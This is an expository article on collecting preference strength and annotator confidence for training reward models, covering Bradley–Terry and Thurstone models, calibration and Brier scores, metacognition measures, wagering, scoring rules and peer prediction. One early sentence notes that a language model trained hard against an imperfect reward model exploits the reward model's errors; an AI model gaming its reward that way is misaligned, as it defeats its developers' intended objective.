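# Eliciting the Strength and Confidence of Preferences Between AI Outputs

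## What a comparison says, and what strength and confidence add

Developers train language models partly on human comparisons. A paid annotator reads a prompt and two outputs that a model wrote for it, then picks the better one. The record usually includes only the preference direction (which output the annotator picked). It leaves out the preference strength (how much better the annotator found that output) and the annotator's confidence (how sure they were that it was better).

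Comparisons became the usual format because people find them easier than scoring. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an annotator may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 points or 8.1, yet still choose readily between two answers. Many interfaces also ask how much better the chosen answer is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a five-point scale that runs from a clear win for A through a tie to a clear win for B, and an eight-point scale without a tie that some early projects used. A graded comparison is a choice between two outputs that comes with a strength category, such as "slightly better" or "much better". Most teams discard the grade before training and keep only which output won. Whether this loses anything depends on what the grades measure and what a training method could do with them.

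### From comparisons to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard recipe in three stages. A developer first fine-tunes a pretrained model on good human-written answers. The developer then uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives any single output a numerical score. The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that produces a single number. In the last stage, the language model responds to prompts, the reward model scores the outputs, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. A penalty discourages the language model from drifting far from the starting model, because a language model trained hard against an imperfect reward model tends to exploit the reward model's errors.

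If τ is the weight of that penalty, the ideal trained model gives each output a probability proportional to the starting model's probability times exp(reward/τ). For two outputs to the same prompt, training therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(Δ/τ), where Δ is A's reward minus B's. With τ = 1, a Δ of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 1.6 and a Δ of 2 multiplies them by 7.4. The size of Δ therefore affects the model's behavior, although the annotator supplied only its sign.

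Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges this formula to compute the reward difference from the probabilities that the language model and its starting version give to the two outputs. It can then train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### The Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's law

To get from picks to scores, a developer needs an assumption about how scores produce picks. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model:

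P(A beats B) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ)

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of them, and a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

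Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is now the score of the chosen output minus the score of the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen output leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Each training step pushes the scores apart in proportion to 1 − σ(Δ), the probability that the reward model gave to the rejected output, so a pick that the model already predicts well hardly changes the scores.

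The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927, and its parts have a more concrete meaning. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that people contradict themselves: an observer who compares the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions does not always prefer the same one. Thurstone supposed that every look at a specimen produces a momentary impression of its excellence. The impressions scatter around a typical value, widely if the specimen is ambiguous, and the observer picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. With normally distributed impressions,

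P(A beats B) = Φ(Δ/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, Δ is the distance between the two typical values and s is the noise in the judgment, that is, the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. In full, s = √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B), where σ_A and σ_B are the scatters of the two specimens (not to be confused with the logistic function σ) and r is the correlation between them. Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, assumes that all specimens scatter equally and independently. The noise is then √2 times the scatter of a single specimen for every pair, and the win rate alone fixes the distance.

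*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares the two models. Normal noise leads to Thurstone's formula and logistic noise to Bradley–Terry's, and in practice the curves are close. The more important difference is that the usual Bradley–Terry model has no s, so it treats every pair as equally noisy. A larger reward difference then always means a higher win probability, and vice versa, so strength and confidence become one quantity.

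### How strength and confidence come apart

In Thurstone's formula, strength is Δ and confidence depends on Δ/s, so an annotator can be more confident in a weak preference than in a strong one. Suppose two summaries are identical except that one contains a spelling mistake. The annotator cares a little about the mistake and has almost no doubt about which summary is better, so Δ might be 0.5 and s might be 0.2. Then Δ/s is 2.5, and the clean summary wins 99% of the time. Now suppose one of two long plans rests on a serious flaw that is hard to spot. The difference matters a great deal but the judgment is shaky, so Δ and s might both be 2. Then Δ/s is 1, and the sound plan wins 84% of the time.

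Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C, in rising order of excellence. Each specimen's standard deviation is 1.5 times that of the one before. B's typical value is one of A's standard deviations above A's, and C's is one of B's standard deviations above B's. Observers prefer B to A in 71% of judgments and C to B in 71%, although the difference between B and C is 1.5 times as large as the difference between A and B.

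The noise depends on the annotator as well as the pair. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each annotator a reliability β, so that the win probability becomes σ(βΔ). A high β has the same effect as a small s. A careful annotator's picks follow the reward more closely than a careless one's, even when both care equally about the difference.

### One comparison per pair

Thurstone assumed that the observer judges each pair often enough to yield a proportion. Comparisons collected to rank whole chatbots come close to meeting this assumption. Sun and colleagues cite a public arena in which 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In contrast, a reward model dataset with N outputs typically holds N/2 comparisons, so each output appears in only one comparison, judged by one annotator.

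A single pick is compatible with a true win rate of 55% or 99%. Minimizing the loss on that one comparison doesn't determine the win rate either, because −log σ(Δ) keeps falling as the difference Δ grows, so the best-fitting difference is infinite.

Scores are finite only because the reward model generalizes across pairs. It computes each score from features of the text, and different pairs share features. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features. Liu and colleagues show that training this version amounts to logistic regression on the differences in features between the two outputs in each pair. A feature's weight then reflects how regularly outputs with that feature win.

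This regularity is a win rate, which can be a misleading measure of strength. Suppose a dataset contains 100 pairs like the two summaries and 100 pairs like the two plans, each pair judged once. The clean summary wins 99 times and the sound plan 84 times. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these frequencies gives the spelling mistake a reward difference of ln(99/1) = 4.6 and the hidden flaw one of ln(84/16) = 1.7, but the true strengths were 0.5 and 2. The reward model has the right sign in both cases but wrongly gives the spelling mistake the larger difference, and reinforcement learning will then use these incorrect sizes.

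More data of the same kind would not fix this error, which comes from assuming equal noise. *Time will tell* (2018), a paper on noisy choice in economics, makes the general point that choices reveal nothing about preferences until the analyst assumes something about the distribution of the noise. Developers can either defend the assumption of equal noise or collect further evidence on the strength of preferences.

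### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Asking for strength raises the question of what kind of number the answer is. The standard terms for this come from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which classifies scales by which changes to their numbers preserve the information they carry.

- An ordinal scale gives order only. The hardness of minerals is the classic example, and any relabeling that keeps the order serves as well as the original numbers.
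- An interval scale also makes differences comparable. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales: the unit and the zero are conventions, so "ten degrees warmer" has a meaning and "twice as warm" has none.
- A ratio scale has a true zero, as length and weight do. Only the unit is free, and "twice as long" makes sense.

Interval and ratio data are both cardinal. Bradley–Terry scores are meant to lie on an interval scale. Their zero is arbitrary, and the noise in the comparisons sets their unit.

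The strength labels "slightly better", "better" and "much better" have a known order, but the steps between them may not be equal, so the labels are only ordinal unless someone shows otherwise. Coding them as 1, 2 and 3 treats the steps as equal, and that choice can change a result. Suppose one model beats a baseline on two prompts with the label "better" both times, and another earns "slightly better" once and "much better" once. Both models average 2 under this coding. If the labels are coded as 1, 2 and 10, which keeps the same order, the second model wins by 5.5 to 2. Stevens warned that averages of ordinal data are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, but conceded that psychologists who computed them anyway had often got useful results.

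### Calibration

Confidence answers have an advantage here because they can be tested. If an annotator says "80% sure" about many pairs, an analyst can count how often the annotator was right. Calibration is the agreement between stated or predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 80% of the cases given 80% should come true. A reliability table compares the two within each band of probability. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) includes an early example for 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau.

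| Forecast probability of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 50% |

It rained more often in each higher forecast band, so the forecasts were informative, but they were much too high. When the forecaster put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time. An analyst with this table can correct the next forecast by reading "80–100%" as 50%. With enough recorded outcomes, the analyst can assign a probability to a phrase like "much better" in the same way.

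The Brier score sums up a set of forecasts in one number. For events with two outcomes, its modern form is the average of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Perfect forecasts score 0, answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and being certain of the wrong outcome every time scores 1. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for both outcomes, so its scores are twice as large. In a worked example of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the forecaster scored 0.19 on the original version, while forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

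The score rewards honest answers. An annotator who believes they have a 60% chance of being right expects a score of 0.24 from saying so and a worse score, 0.40, from claiming certainty. The score also rewards giving higher confidence to labels that are more likely to be right, which calibration alone does not require. An annotator who is right on three pairs in four and answers "75%" for every pair is perfectly calibrated, but those answers don't help separate right labels from wrong ones.

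### Three targets for a confidence answer

To check whether an annotator was right that "A is better than B", the analyst must first decide what counts as being right. The judgment could count as right if it matches the same annotator's choice on a repeat, another annotator's choice, or an expert's verdict. A rain forecast is easier to check because everyone can agree afterwards whether it rained.

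The right confidence number depends on what it is meant to predict, even when the underlying impression is the same. Suppose an annotator's impression puts A ahead by exactly one standard deviation of the noise, and nothing else is known about the pair. The chance that A is better by the annotator's own settled standard is Φ(1), or 84%, so an expert who applied that standard without noise would confirm the pick 84% of the time. The annotator would repeat it only 76% of the time, because a second look brings fresh noise. If a second annotator's settled view of the pair differs from the first's by an amount with the same standard deviation as the noise, the two agree about 72% of the time. A rating of "84% sure" is therefore well calibrated as a prediction of the expert's verdict, but overconfident as a prediction of either the annotator's own repeat choice or the second annotator's choice.

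Thurstone distinguished a single observer who judges repeatedly (Case I) from a group whose members each judge once (Case II). He thought it safe to extend the first case to the second only if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices. In Sun and colleagues' account of what Bradley–Terry assumes about annotators, all the noise comes from differences between people. Each annotator has a fixed bias and would always give the same answer to the same pair, so chance enters only through which annotator gets the pair.

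Real annotators do not always make the same choice twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries on a five-point scale. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same side in 68.0% of cases: 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first said "much better" (73.9%), and 17 of the 29 where they had said "slightly better" (58.6%). The 15-point gap is in the expected direction, but with so few pairs its standard error is about 11 points, and only ten people took part. The paper nevertheless kept only the 291 "much better" pairs for its reward model, using answers about strength as a measure of reliability.

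Agreement between two annotators depends heavily on the treatment of ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, two human judges gave the same answer in 44.0% of comparisons (confidence interval 30% to 58%) and picked opposite winners in only 10%. In the rest, one judge saw a tie and the other saw a winner. An annotator asked "how likely is a colleague to agree with you?" could truthfully answer 44% or 90%, so the question would have to specify whether a tie and a winner count as agreement.

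An expert can disagree with a choice that an annotator makes consistently and that other annotators share. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models, in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer names Jacob Zuma, and the answer that the user preferred names Cyril Ramaphosa. An annotator whose knowledge was some years out of date could have picked Zuma on every repeat, and other annotators with the same outdated knowledge would have agreed. Only checking the facts exposes that kind of error. For a poem or a joke, there may be no expert who can settle which answer is better, so an analyst has only the other two targets to use.

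### Two uses of strength

Preference strength makes it possible to weigh gains on some prompts against losses on others. Reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward over all prompts, and a change to a model rarely improves every answer. Suppose a change makes 60% of answers better by 0.5 and 40% of them worse by 2. The new model wins 60% of comparisons against the old one, but the average reward falls by 0.5. Preference directions alone would favor the change, and there is a formal proof that ordinal data cannot in general identify the best model. Order is enough for picking the best of several outputs to one prompt, because any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same winner. Sun and colleagues conclude from this that a reward model needs only the right order, but an average over prompts also depends on the size of each gain and loss.

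The other use is to learn more from each label. A label that gives only the direction of a preference carries at most one bit of information, while an answer on an eight-point scale can carry up to three. The extra detail should help most when the direction is almost certain. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), which is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.01 for a pair with a 99% favorite. When a good answer beats a nonsensical one, the reward model learns almost nothing from the direction about the distance between them, but a rating of "much better" at least indicates that the distance is large.

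A developer can build the label into the loss in several ways, which do not all treat it as the same quantity. The Llama 2 loss subtracts a margin term m from Δ, which treats the label as a distance between rewards. A soft label replaces the all-or-nothing target with a probability such as 0.75, which treats the label as a win rate. For the two summaries, "slightly better" accurately describes the strength of the preference. But converting it into a soft label of 0.6 trains the reward model to predict that annotators will disagree about a spelling mistake in four cases out of ten, when they actually disagree in one out of a hundred.

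## Confidence ratings and wagers in laboratory experiments

A soft label is only as accurate as the confidence it is based on, and researchers can rarely check that confidence in preference data. Laboratory experiments make this check possible because the experimenter usually knows the right answer. For example, a participant looks at two circles of dots for less than a second, picks the one with more dots and then says how sure they are. After a few hundred trials, the experimenter can tell how well the participant's confidence predicted whether they were correct.

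### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory treats the participant's answer much as Thurstone treated a judgment of handwriting. Suppose a faint light comes on in half the trials, and the participant has to say each time whether it did. Every trial produces an internal impression of brightness. The impressions vary at random but are stronger on average when the light is on, and the participant answers "yes" whenever the impression exceeds a personal threshold, the criterion. The participant's ability to detect the light is the distance between the two average impressions, in standard deviations of the noise. Its symbol is d′ ("d-prime"). If the noise is normal and equally large with and without the light,

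d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of lit trials on which the participant says "yes", and the false alarm rate is the share of unlit trials on which they do. The function z is the inverse of Φ.

A participant with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. Another who says "yes" more readily might have 93% hits and 31% false alarms, which also gives a d′ of 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2. The second participant sees the light equally well but gets fewer trials right (81% instead of 84%) because they have a lower threshold for saying "yes".

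### Bias and sensitivity

The same separation applies to confidence ratings. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish the type 1 judgment, which is the participant's answer, from the type 2 judgment, which is their confidence in it. Bias is a participant's general tendency to report high confidence. Sensitivity is how much more confident they are when right than when wrong, and it can be excellent even in someone who is badly overconfident.

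Take an annotator who judges 100 pairs with known answers, gets 70 right and rates each judgment on three levels:

| | Unsure | Fairly sure | Very sure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21 | 28 | 21 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 9 | 6 | 30 |

If only "very sure" counts as high confidence, the annotator gives high confidence to 30% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. If "fairly sure" counts too, the shares are 70% and 50%. The type 2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs of shares, with the share for right answers on the vertical axis, and joins them with lines running from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An area of 0.5 means the ratings are no better than chance at separating right answers from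 wrong ones, and an area of 1 means they separate them perfectly. This annotator's area is 0.605.

The area depends only on the order of the ratings. If the three levels stand for 60%, 75% and 90%, the annotator's average confidence is 74%, slightly above their accuracy. If they stand for 80%, 90% and 100%, average confidence is 89% and the annotator is overconfident by 19 points, but the area is still 0.605. A plain correlation between confidence and accuracy does depend on the values assigned to the levels. Fleming and Lau give the example of a participant who rates every trial as low confidence out of shyness, in which case researchers cannot infer from the correlation what the participant privately knew.

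The Brier score combines both aspects, and a standard decomposition takes them apart again:

Brier score = O + C − R

O is the variance of the outcomes, which for a participant with accuracy a is a(1 − a). C measures miscalibration as the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of correct answers at that probability. R, the resolution, measures how much that share varies between stated probabilities. Fleming and Lau describe a participant who is right 60% of the time and says "90%" after every right answer and "80%" after every wrong one. O is 0.24, C is 0.262 and R is 0.24, so the score is 0.262, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Yet the ratings are as informative as possible, because an analyst who knew the pattern could replace "90%" with 100% and "80%" with 0%, which would reduce the score to zero.

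An analyst can therefore use pairs with known answers to correct bias afterwards, but not poor sensitivity, because relabeling the ratings cannot separate right and wrong answers that received the same rating. For an analyst who wants to weight comparisons by confidence, an overconfident annotator is a smaller problem than one whose confidence is unrelated to their accuracy.

### Meta-d′ and the number of trials it needs

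The type 2 area rises when the task gets easier. A participant who guesses blindly can't have any sensitivity, because their right answers are due to chance. Under the signal detection model, a participant who puts all the available evidence into their confidence ratings reaches an area of 0.67 when they are right 70% of the time and 0.86 when they are right 90% of the time. So comparing the areas of an annotator who got easy pairs and one who got hard pairs would be unfair to the second.

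Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ an ideal participant would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence ratings, and the analyst compares it with the participant's actual d′. The ratio meta-d′/d′ is the participant's metacognitive efficiency. A participant who is right 70% of the time and favors neither answer has a d′ of about 1.05. If their meta-d′ is 0.73, their efficiency is 0.7, and their confidence ratings don't reflect 30% of the evidence behind their answers.

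The correction works less well than its inventors hoped. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, examined 17 measures, including meta-d′ and the type 2 area, on six large datasets. Bias affected most of them only weakly, but many still depended strongly on task performance. To test whether the measures could detect a loss of sensitivity, Rahnev also altered 2% of the trials, lowering confidence by one point after right answers and raising it by one point after wrong ones. With 400 trials, the average measure fell by about one standard deviation of its normal fluctuation. With 50 trials, it fell by a third of a standard deviation, too little to notice in practice. Scores from two halves of the same data agreed very well, but most measures gave inconsistent scores when the same people were tested again. A company that scored its annotators'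 sensitivity on 50 test pairs would mostly be measuring noise, and even a precise score might not predict an annotator's score on a later test.

Experimenters can also remove bias when they ask the question. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, a review of measures of awareness, describes experiments in which participants make two perceptual decisions and then choose the one they think is more likely to be correct. Someone who is confident about everything still has to pick one. The method only ranks decisions by confidence, and it needs two decisions for every confidence judgment, but an annotation interface could easily copy it.

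### Choices between snacks

A choice between two snacks is closer to a choice between two outputs, because only the participant can say which snack is better. In 2013 De Martino, Fleming and colleagues had people make such choices and say how confident they were in each one. Separately, the participants stated what they would pay for each snack, under a payment rule that rewards honest prices. The difference between two prices measures preference strength without relying on the confidence rating. The prices also substitute for a right answer, since a choice counts as correct if the participant took the snack they priced higher.

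Fleming and Lau cite this study for how it measures sensitivity. The analyst divides the choices into high and low confidence and fits a curve to each group, giving the probability of choosing the right-hand snack as a function of the difference in value. In De Martino and colleagues' data, the curve was steeper for confident choices. Confidence rose with the difference in value, but even at the same difference, confident choices were more likely to agree with the prices. In the notation σ(βΔ) from the previous section, confidence carried information about β as well as Δ. People also differed in how closely their confidence followed their accuracy. De Martino and colleagues explained these results with a model in which a noisy comparison of the two values unfolds over time and confidence reflects the state of that comparison.

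Prices are noisy too, so some choices may be scored as wrong only because the price was inaccurate. In experiments with dots, the experimenter controls the evidence, which *Sources of confidence in value-based choice* suggests is why most knowledge about confidence comes from studies of perception. Still, other groups have adopted the design. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, 31 hungry participants bid for each snack, then chose between pairs and rated their confidence in having chosen well. In one condition they picked the snack they would rather eat, and in another the one they would rather avoid.

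People can also be unsure what a single item is worth to them. *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making* (Lee and Coricelli, 2020) measured this uncertainty in three ways and found that it affected how consistently people chose, how confident they were and how long they took, beyond the effect of the difference in value between the options. This is direct evidence against the Bradley–Terry model's assumption of equal noise.

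### Betting on an answer

Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, gives reasons to have participants bet on their answers instead of rating their confidence: they can exaggerate a rating without penalty, and "fairly sure" means different things to different people. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey had introduced the method two years earlier as a test of whether people are aware of what they know. The participant answers a question, then stakes a small or large sum on the answer, winning the stake if right and losing it if wrong.

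Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness* describes the results. Brain damage had left one participant, G.Y., able to respond to objects in part of his visual field without any experience of seeing them. He detected a faint pattern correctly in 70% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, but placed the high stake on only 48% of his correct answers. In another task, healthy participants memorized strings of letters and then judged whether new strings followed the same hidden rules. They were right 81% of the time, and placed the high stake on 45% of their right answers and 32% of their wrong ones.

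These percentages imply that the participants were right on about 78% of the trials where they bet low. With stakes of 1 and 2, always betting high would have earned them an average of 1.24 per trial, but they earned about 0.92. Persaud and colleagues concluded that the participants weren't aware that their answers were correct.

Dislike of losing is another explanation. Suppose a participant can stake 1 or 5 and believes that their answer is right with probability p. A stake of s wins s(2p − 1) on average, so a participant who cares only about average winnings stakes 5 whenever p exceeds 1/2. A participant who gives losses double weight values the same stake at s(p − 2(1 − p)), or s(3p − 2), and stakes 5 only when p exceeds 2/3. If both are 60% sure, the first stakes 5 and the second stakes 1. In general, someone who weights losses λ times as heavily as gains switches from 1 to 5 at p =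 λ/(1 + λ).

Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, tested this by varying the stakes while keeping the task the same. Thirteen participants decided whether briefly flashed letters formed a word, in 2,880 trials each. The low stake was always 50 pence and the high stake was £1, £2, £5 or £10. As the high stake grew, participants chose it less often after correct answers, although they recognized the words equally well throughout. In the simple formula above, the switching point doesn't depend on the size of the stakes, so Fleming and Dolan used a model in which the value of gains also levels off faster than the pain of losses. The best-fitting weight on losses ranged from 1.94 to 4.53 across participants and averaged 2.74.

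The larger stakes mainly changed bias, which an analyst could in principle correct. But for the hardest words, a type 2 version of d′ also fell, from 0.91 with a £1 stake to 0.50 with a £10 stake. If that drop is real, high stakes made participants worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. It may be an artifact, though, because type 2 d′ assumes normal distributions with equal variance. Fleming and Lau later explained that confidence data violate that assumption, so a change in bias can look like a change in sensitivity.

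In *Gambling on the unconscious*, Dienes and Seth (2009) compared bets with verbal confidence reports. Seventy students did the letter-string task. After each answer, 40 of them staked one or two sweets, and the other 30 said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. Both groups were right about two thirds of the time. The betting group staked one sweet in 63% of trials, and the verbal group said "guess" in 46%. Accuracy was 10.5 percentage points higher with high stakes than with low ones, and 15.2 points higher with "sure" than with "guess". The difference between these two gaps wasn't statistically significant, but the data ruled out an advantage of more than 2 points for betting.

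To measure risk aversion, Dienes and Seth also asked the students what they would pay for a one-in-ten chance of a prize. Among those who bet, the more risk-averse students appeared to have less insight into their own accuracy, with a correlation of 0.52. Among those who answered in words, Dienes and Seth found no significant correlation. The groups were small, with only 30 and 20 students, but the two correlations differed significantly.

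In a second experiment, 30 students could bet either on their own answer or on a card that had an even chance of winning a sweet. They could not lose anything, so fear of losses could not affect their choice. Risk aversion no longer correlated with the results, and the students bet on the card in only 28% of trials. They were right 75% of the time when they bet on their own answers and 58% of the time when they bet on the card. The students therefore still had some knowledge they were not aware of, but much of the caution in the first experiment seems to have come from the bet itself.

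### Scoring rules and matching probabilities

A choice between two stakes reveals only whether confidence is above or below some threshold. A quadratic scoring rule pays for a full probability. If a participant reports q, the payment is 1 − (1 − q)² when the answer is right and 1 − q² when it is wrong. This is 1 minus the squared error in the Brier score. Suppose the participant believes that the answer is right with probability 0.7:

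| Report | Payment if right | Payment if wrong | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

An honest report earns the highest expected score, and a misreport lowers that score by the square of its distance from the true belief. Small misreports therefore lose very little: reporting 0.6 or 0.8 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected score by only 0.01. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, an experiment on judging motion, used the same rule with a maximum of 100 points per decision and paid £1 for every 15,000 points. Participants who misreported their confidence by ten percentage points lost one point on average, worth less than a hundredth of a penny.

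Risk aversion also distorts the reports. A report of 0.5 pays 0.75 for certain, which attracts participants who dislike uncertain payments. A participant whose utility is the square root of the payment, a common textbook assumption, would report about 0.65 when they believe the probability is 0.7.

Matching probabilities avoid this problem, and they extend the bet on a card to any level of confidence. The participant holds a ticket that wins a prize if their answer is right. They name the lowest chance of winning for which they would swap that ticket for a lottery with the same prize. The computer then draws a chance at random. If it is higher than the one they named, they get a lottery with that chance of winning. Otherwise they keep their ticket. Suppose a participant is 70% confident but names 90%. If the computer draws 80%, they keep a 70% chance when they could have had 80%. If they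 name 50% and the computer draws 60%, they swap a 70% chance for a 60% one. Only an honest answer avoids both mistakes. Every outcome is either the same prize or nothing, so a higher chance of winning is better whatever the participant's attitude to risk.

*Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory* (Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud, 2014) compared the two payment rules with an unpaid rating from 0 to 100. Each of the 113 participants used one method for 100 judgments about which of two circles contained more dots. The researchers used each participant's success rate to calculate how an ideal observer with the same eyesight would have distributed their confidence, then measured how far the participant's actual reports were from that ideal.

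| Method | Reports of exactly 50% | Reports of exactly 100% | Distance from the ideal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probability | 3.8% | 22.6% | 0.33 |
| Plain rating | 7.5% | 25.0% | 0.42 |
| Quadratic scoring rule | 25.5% | 39.8% | 0.42 |

(The distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, averaged over participants.)

Matching probabilities came closest to the ideal. The scoring rule produced many reports at 50%, as risk aversion predicts, and even more at 100%, which risk aversion can't explain. All three groups were overconfident. When participants reported 100%, they were right 86.9% of the time.

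Massoni and colleagues recommend matching probabilities, but two details of the design weaken the case. The rating scale was pre-filled at 75%, and many participants left it there, which moved the plain ratings away from the ideal. Participants under the scoring rule chose among lettered pairs of payments and never saw a probability, so the unfamiliar format may partly explain that rule's worse results. Stronger incentives probably don't explain the result, since a ten-point misreport cost about a tenth of a cent under both payment rules. The type 2 areas also fell short of the ideal by similar amounts, 0.07 with matching probabilities and 0.06 with each of the other methods. Matching probabilities made the reported numbers more realistic, but there is no sign that payment made participants better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

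Later studies found problems with complicated payment rules. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, studied the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize and so should also be immune to risk aversion. When participants were fully informed about the incentives, more than 40% of reports were false, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. The false reports were too cautious. Participants were most truthful when the researchers withheld the numbers behind the rule, even though the rule's justification rests on those numbers. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarizes an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, who tested payment rules of this kind against simply asking. The payment rules did not always produce better data, despite their theoretical advantages.

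For online annotators who judge hundreds of pairs, a plain percentage scale with no pre-filled value looks like the sensible default. An analyst can use pairs with known answers to correct the scale's bias.

### Bets on other annotators

All these bets can only be settled if there is a correct answer, and a choice between two poems has none. A bet on the better poem could pay out if the annotator makes the same choice a week later, but the annotator could win just by remembering the first choice and repeating it.

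Another annotator's choice is a better event to bet on. The first annotator could estimate the probability that a colleague will prefer A and be paid under a quadratic scoring rule once the colleague has answered. This measures one of the kinds of confidence described in the previous section, the chance that another annotator agrees. But it doesn't reward annotators for reporting their own preferences honestly, because the payment depends only on the forecast's accuracy.

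Paying both annotators when they agree would make things worse. Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer the longer of two answers on a certain kind of pair. An annotator who prefers the longer answer thinks there is an 84% chance that a colleague does too. An annotator who prefers the shorter answer treats their own opinion as evidence about the pair and thinks there is a 64% chance that a colleague prefers the longer one. The second annotator therefore has a 36% chance of agreement if they are honest and a 64% chance if they lie.

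Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, removes this temptation. The system converts each annotator's choice into a forecast of the colleague's preference and applies a scoring rule to it. Here the forecast probability that the colleague prefers the longer answer is 0.84 if the annotator reports preferring the longer answer and 0.64 if they report preferring the shorter one. An annotator with the minority preference for the shorter answer believes the probability is 0.64, so under the quadratic rule they expect a score of 0.77 from an honest answer and 0.73 from a lie.

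The method depends on strong assumptions. The system's designer has to know the figures 0.84 and 0.64 in advance, and all annotators have to share them. Honesty maximizes an annotator's earnings only if the colleague is honest too. If all annotators agree to always choose the longer answer without reading, each earns 0.97 per pair, while honest annotators earn 0.85 on average.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, does not require the designer to know the probabilities. Every annotator gives their own choice and also predicts what share of annotators will make each choice. An answer then earns

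ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose the annotators predict that 20% will prefer B, and 30% actually do. Those who chose B earn ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and those who chose A earn ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. A second payment rewards accurate predictions. Honesty pays because people treat their own opinion as evidence about the opinions of others. Someone who prefers B expects B to be more popular than the rest of the group predicts, so B is the answer that they expect to be surprisingly common.

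Prelec's proof assumes a large group of annotators who start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and who update them rationally. It also assumes that people with the same opinion make the same prediction. As with peer prediction, answering honestly is the best strategy only if the others do too. Real annotators may not reason this way, and the evidence on scoring rules suggests that many would not understand why honesty is in their interest.

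Neither peer prediction nor the truth serum detects a mistake that everyone shares, such as the outdated belief about South Africa's president, and neither measures preference strength. Peer prediction also needs at least two annotators for every pair, and the truth serum needs many more, but most reward model datasets have only one annotator per pair.

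## Ratings against rankings in survey research

To learn how strong a preference is, a developer usually has to ask annotators for a grade, and survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to trust such grades. Some prefer rankings, in which people put items in order, to ratings, in which people grade each item on its own. A graded comparison combines the two, since its direction is a ranking of two outputs and its strength label is a rating of the gap between them. The strength label can therefore go wrong in the same ways as other ratings.

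### Thirteen qualities in a child

Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, compared ratings with rankings in an experiment within the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Respondents saw a card listing 13 qualities of a child, such as honesty, good manners and an interest in how things work. A randomly chosen third rated every quality on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important". The others picked the three most desirable qualities and the most desirable of those, then the three least important and the least important of those.

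A working-paper version, *The Measurement of Values for Children*, gives detailed results for 655 parents who ranked the values and 318 who rated them. The two formats produced nearly the same average order, with a rank correlation of 0.97. In both, the top value was honesty and the bottom value was acting as a boy or girl should.

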